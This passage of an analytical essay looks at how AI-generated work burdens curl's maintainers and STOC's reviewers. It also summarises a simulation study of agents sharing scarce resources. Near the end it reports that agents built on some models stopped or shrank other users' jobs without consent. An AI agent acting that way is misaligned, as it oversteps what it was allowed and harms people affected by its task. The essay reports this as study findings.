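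Many recent findings involve combinations of options that no real program is likely to use. Stenberg (2026) argues in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that treating these as vulnerabilities protects nobody and creates work for everyone who has to install the fixes. Outsiders may rate the same flaws differently. The curl team rated all but one of the flaws it published in 2026 low or medium, while stack.watch shows an average score of 7.6 out of 10. Anyone who trusts the outside score will see a much larger benefit in the same number of fixes.

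Stenberg's choices suggest where additional reports stop helping the curl team and start to burden it. The team asked to join Anthropic's scanning service, so the maintainers expected to benefit from more reports. After the 45 findings, Stenberg thought it reasonable to reconsider taking part if later ones were equally trivial. Another such batch therefore seems to help the team about as much as it burdens it.

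The total effect differs between groups. Users of curl get safer software and do almost none of the checking. The maintainers also get a better product, but they have to spend time checking reports. The total effect also depends on what "without AI" means. If nobody had AI, many of these flaws would have stayed hidden from attackers as well. If only the maintainers refused AI reports, attackers could use the same tools to find the flaws and exploit them. Stenberg considers it impossible to ignore the reports for this reason.

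### Pauses, quotas and new helpers

curl's maintainers have tried several ways to limit the load, somewhat as crayfish remove excess worms. They accepted no security reports in July 2026, a break that Stenberg (2026) announced in *curl summer of bliss*. This resembles an experiment that removes the partner, but flaws that researchers found in July could wait until August. By 18 September, curl had published 45 vulnerabilities that year and had at least 20 more waiting, according to Stenberg's email of that date. The pause gave the maintainers a rest without reducing the number of flaws they had to deal with.

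Since 26 October, researchers have had to post all but the most serious reports in public. A report still takes as much work as before, but more people can share the work, like the suppliers in the two-way model. Only eight reports came in the week to 21 November, but one quiet week is weak evidence that the new rule also reduced the flow. Two weeks later, Anthropic sent another 25 findings, which the team put off until after its next release, according to Stenberg's email of 5 December.

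AI also brings in some of the people who share the work. By late November 2026, curl had accepted code from more than 200 people that year, a record. Stenberg believes AI gave many of the newcomers the help and confidence they needed, and five of them had contributed at least ten changes each. In the ecological models, consumers can help suppliers grow, and an AI tool that turns a curl user into a maintainer would be an unusually direct way of doing this.

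These contributions also create work for Stenberg and others, who have to review them. Quality was uneven in October, and some contributors seemed not to understand the changes their AI agents had written. curl responded by limiting each person to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI. The limit gives contributors a reason to finish one change properly before they submit the next.

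Maintainers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg in April that they saw the same trend in security reports. Stenberg calls that poll unscientific. Projects with more staff may also be able to handle many more reports before the burden exceeds the benefit.

### Twice as many papers for one conference

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, publicly listed 1,665 submissions for its 2027 edition in early November 2026. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* gives a figure of about 800 for 2025 and 2026. This must mean 800 each year, because the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027 based on growth elsewhere, and submissions to two similar conferences had risen by 50% and 66%. STOC's submissions have therefore roughly doubled. At ICLR, a much larger machine learning conference,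 submissions rose from 12,000 to 20,000 and then to 60,000 in two years.

The STOC committee attributes the growth to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The list does not show how many of the 1,665 papers AI helped to write. The final number of papers may be lower, because authors had until 16 November to send a video about their paper, and under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, a paper without one counts as withdrawn.

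Most of the burden falls on reviewers. The committee has 99 members, and if earlier committees were of similar size, the load has grown from about 8 papers per member to 17. Outside reviewers take on part of this work. The committee also worries that attendees would gain little from talks by authors who can't answer basic questions about their own papers.

AI has also brought large benefits to the field. A release from OpenAI included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central claim about how hard some problems are to solve even approximately. According to Aaronson, a computer scientist, Dana Moshkovitz studied the proof with several leading experts and an OpenAI model, then explained it in public talks. One such result may matter more than hundreds of routine papers, so the number of submissions is a poor measure of AI's total benefit. Understanding the proof also took experts' time,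 and the reviewers of 1,665 papers are short of time.

More submissions help the conference itself because the committee can choose from more papers. An invented example shows how this benefit levels off. Suppose STOC accepts 200 papers, submission quality follows a bell curve with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, and reviewers always pick the best.

| Submissions | Average quality of accepted papers | Gain per 100 extra submissions |
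|---|---|---|
| 800 | 62.7 | |
| 1,665 | 66.7 | 0.46 |
| 3,330 | 69.8 | 0.19 |

The work of reviewing rises in proportion to submissions, as in the earlier illustrations, while the gain from each extra hundred falls by more than half.

Overworked reviewers could also choose less well, and then the total effect might be negative. Suppose the correlation between review scores and true quality is 0.8 when there are 800 submissions, and the accepted papers average 60.2 points. If the correlation falls to 0.61 when there are 1,665 submissions, the average is still 60.2, and the extra reviewing has gained nothing. If it falls further, the programme will be worse than before. The example also assumes that the new papers are as good as the old ones, while the committee expects many more mediocre ones.

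STOC will announce its decisions on 1 February 2027, so the quality of the enlarged pool is still unknown. The figures so far show that the load has doubled. The committee's forecast of a falling benefit is plausible, but nobody can test it against the accepted papers yet.

The new rules change who bears the burden of an additional paper. No author may appear on more than five submissions, and all submissions are public and carry their authors' names. Each paper needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which an author explains the work. Reviewers do not have to watch it, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone, which can take much less time than checking a long proof. They may also use AI in their reviews. The first three rules give authors more to lose by submitting a weak paper, and the last reduces the work of reviewing one.

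Submissions exceeded the committee's forecast despite these rules, even though authors knew the limit of five in advance. There might have been even more papers without the limit. STOC also tried to improve papers before review by offering authors feedback for the 2026 edition from an AI tool that looks for mathematical errors (STOC's *Experimental Program*). This could reduce the work each submission creates without reducing the number of submissions.

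### One agent for everyone or one each

At curl and STOC, the burden falls on people who check what AI produces. AI agents can also interfere with one another when their users share a scarce resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) simulated this with 77 scenarios in four settings. In each scenario, several users had requests that one shared resource could not fully satisfy. Either a single agent served all the users, or each user had their own agent. They ran most scenarios 20 times in each arrangement.

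In the first setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget. In the second, four programmers wanted to add their changes to the same software before a deadline. In the third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which meant moving and rebooking other patients. The table gives results for two of Anthropic's models when separate agents could send one another messages or comments. The first two rows show the value achieved as a share of the best possible value, and the third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

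| Shared resource | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user in each group made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as separate agents did. A common problem was that an agent completed the order before reading the message about the request.

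Users are worse off in these experiments because fewer of their jobs get done. Without messages, separate agents achieved only 7% and 2% of the best possible value from the computing budget. But communication did not always help. In the clinic, where agents could also leave notes in patients' records, Opus 5 agents had a success rate of 81.0% when they could not message one another, compared with 69.5% when they could.

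Larger teams did worse in the computing setting. The share of agents that took any action fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen for Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol. The average number of active agents therefore fell from 2.6 to 1.6 for Sonnet 5 and rose only from 3.3 to 4 for GPT-5.6-sol. But the larger teams also had different jobs and budgets, so size may not be the only cause.

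Better organisation removed much of the loss. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added an agent to direct the others and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Teams of four and eight then did better than a single agent, but the largest teams did not. In the clinic, stricter instructions on booking and on using information from other callers raised the separate agents' success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, above the single agent's results in the table. For group orders, blocking payment until an agent had read its messages made 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers reran them without changes.

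The researchers compared two ways of organising agents, not users with and without AI, so these results do not show that AI's total effect is negative. Even the separate agents completed some of the work. The loss resembles competition among treehoppers for a limited number of ants.

A group's total can also hide losses to some of its members. In the computing setting, agents built on models from OpenAI and on the Chinese model Qwen stopped or shrank other users' jobs without those users' consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs of the same scenario without it.

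Paliskara and colleagues increased the number of users and agents together. A direct test of density would keep the users, their jobs and the budget the same and give each user zero, one, two or four agents.
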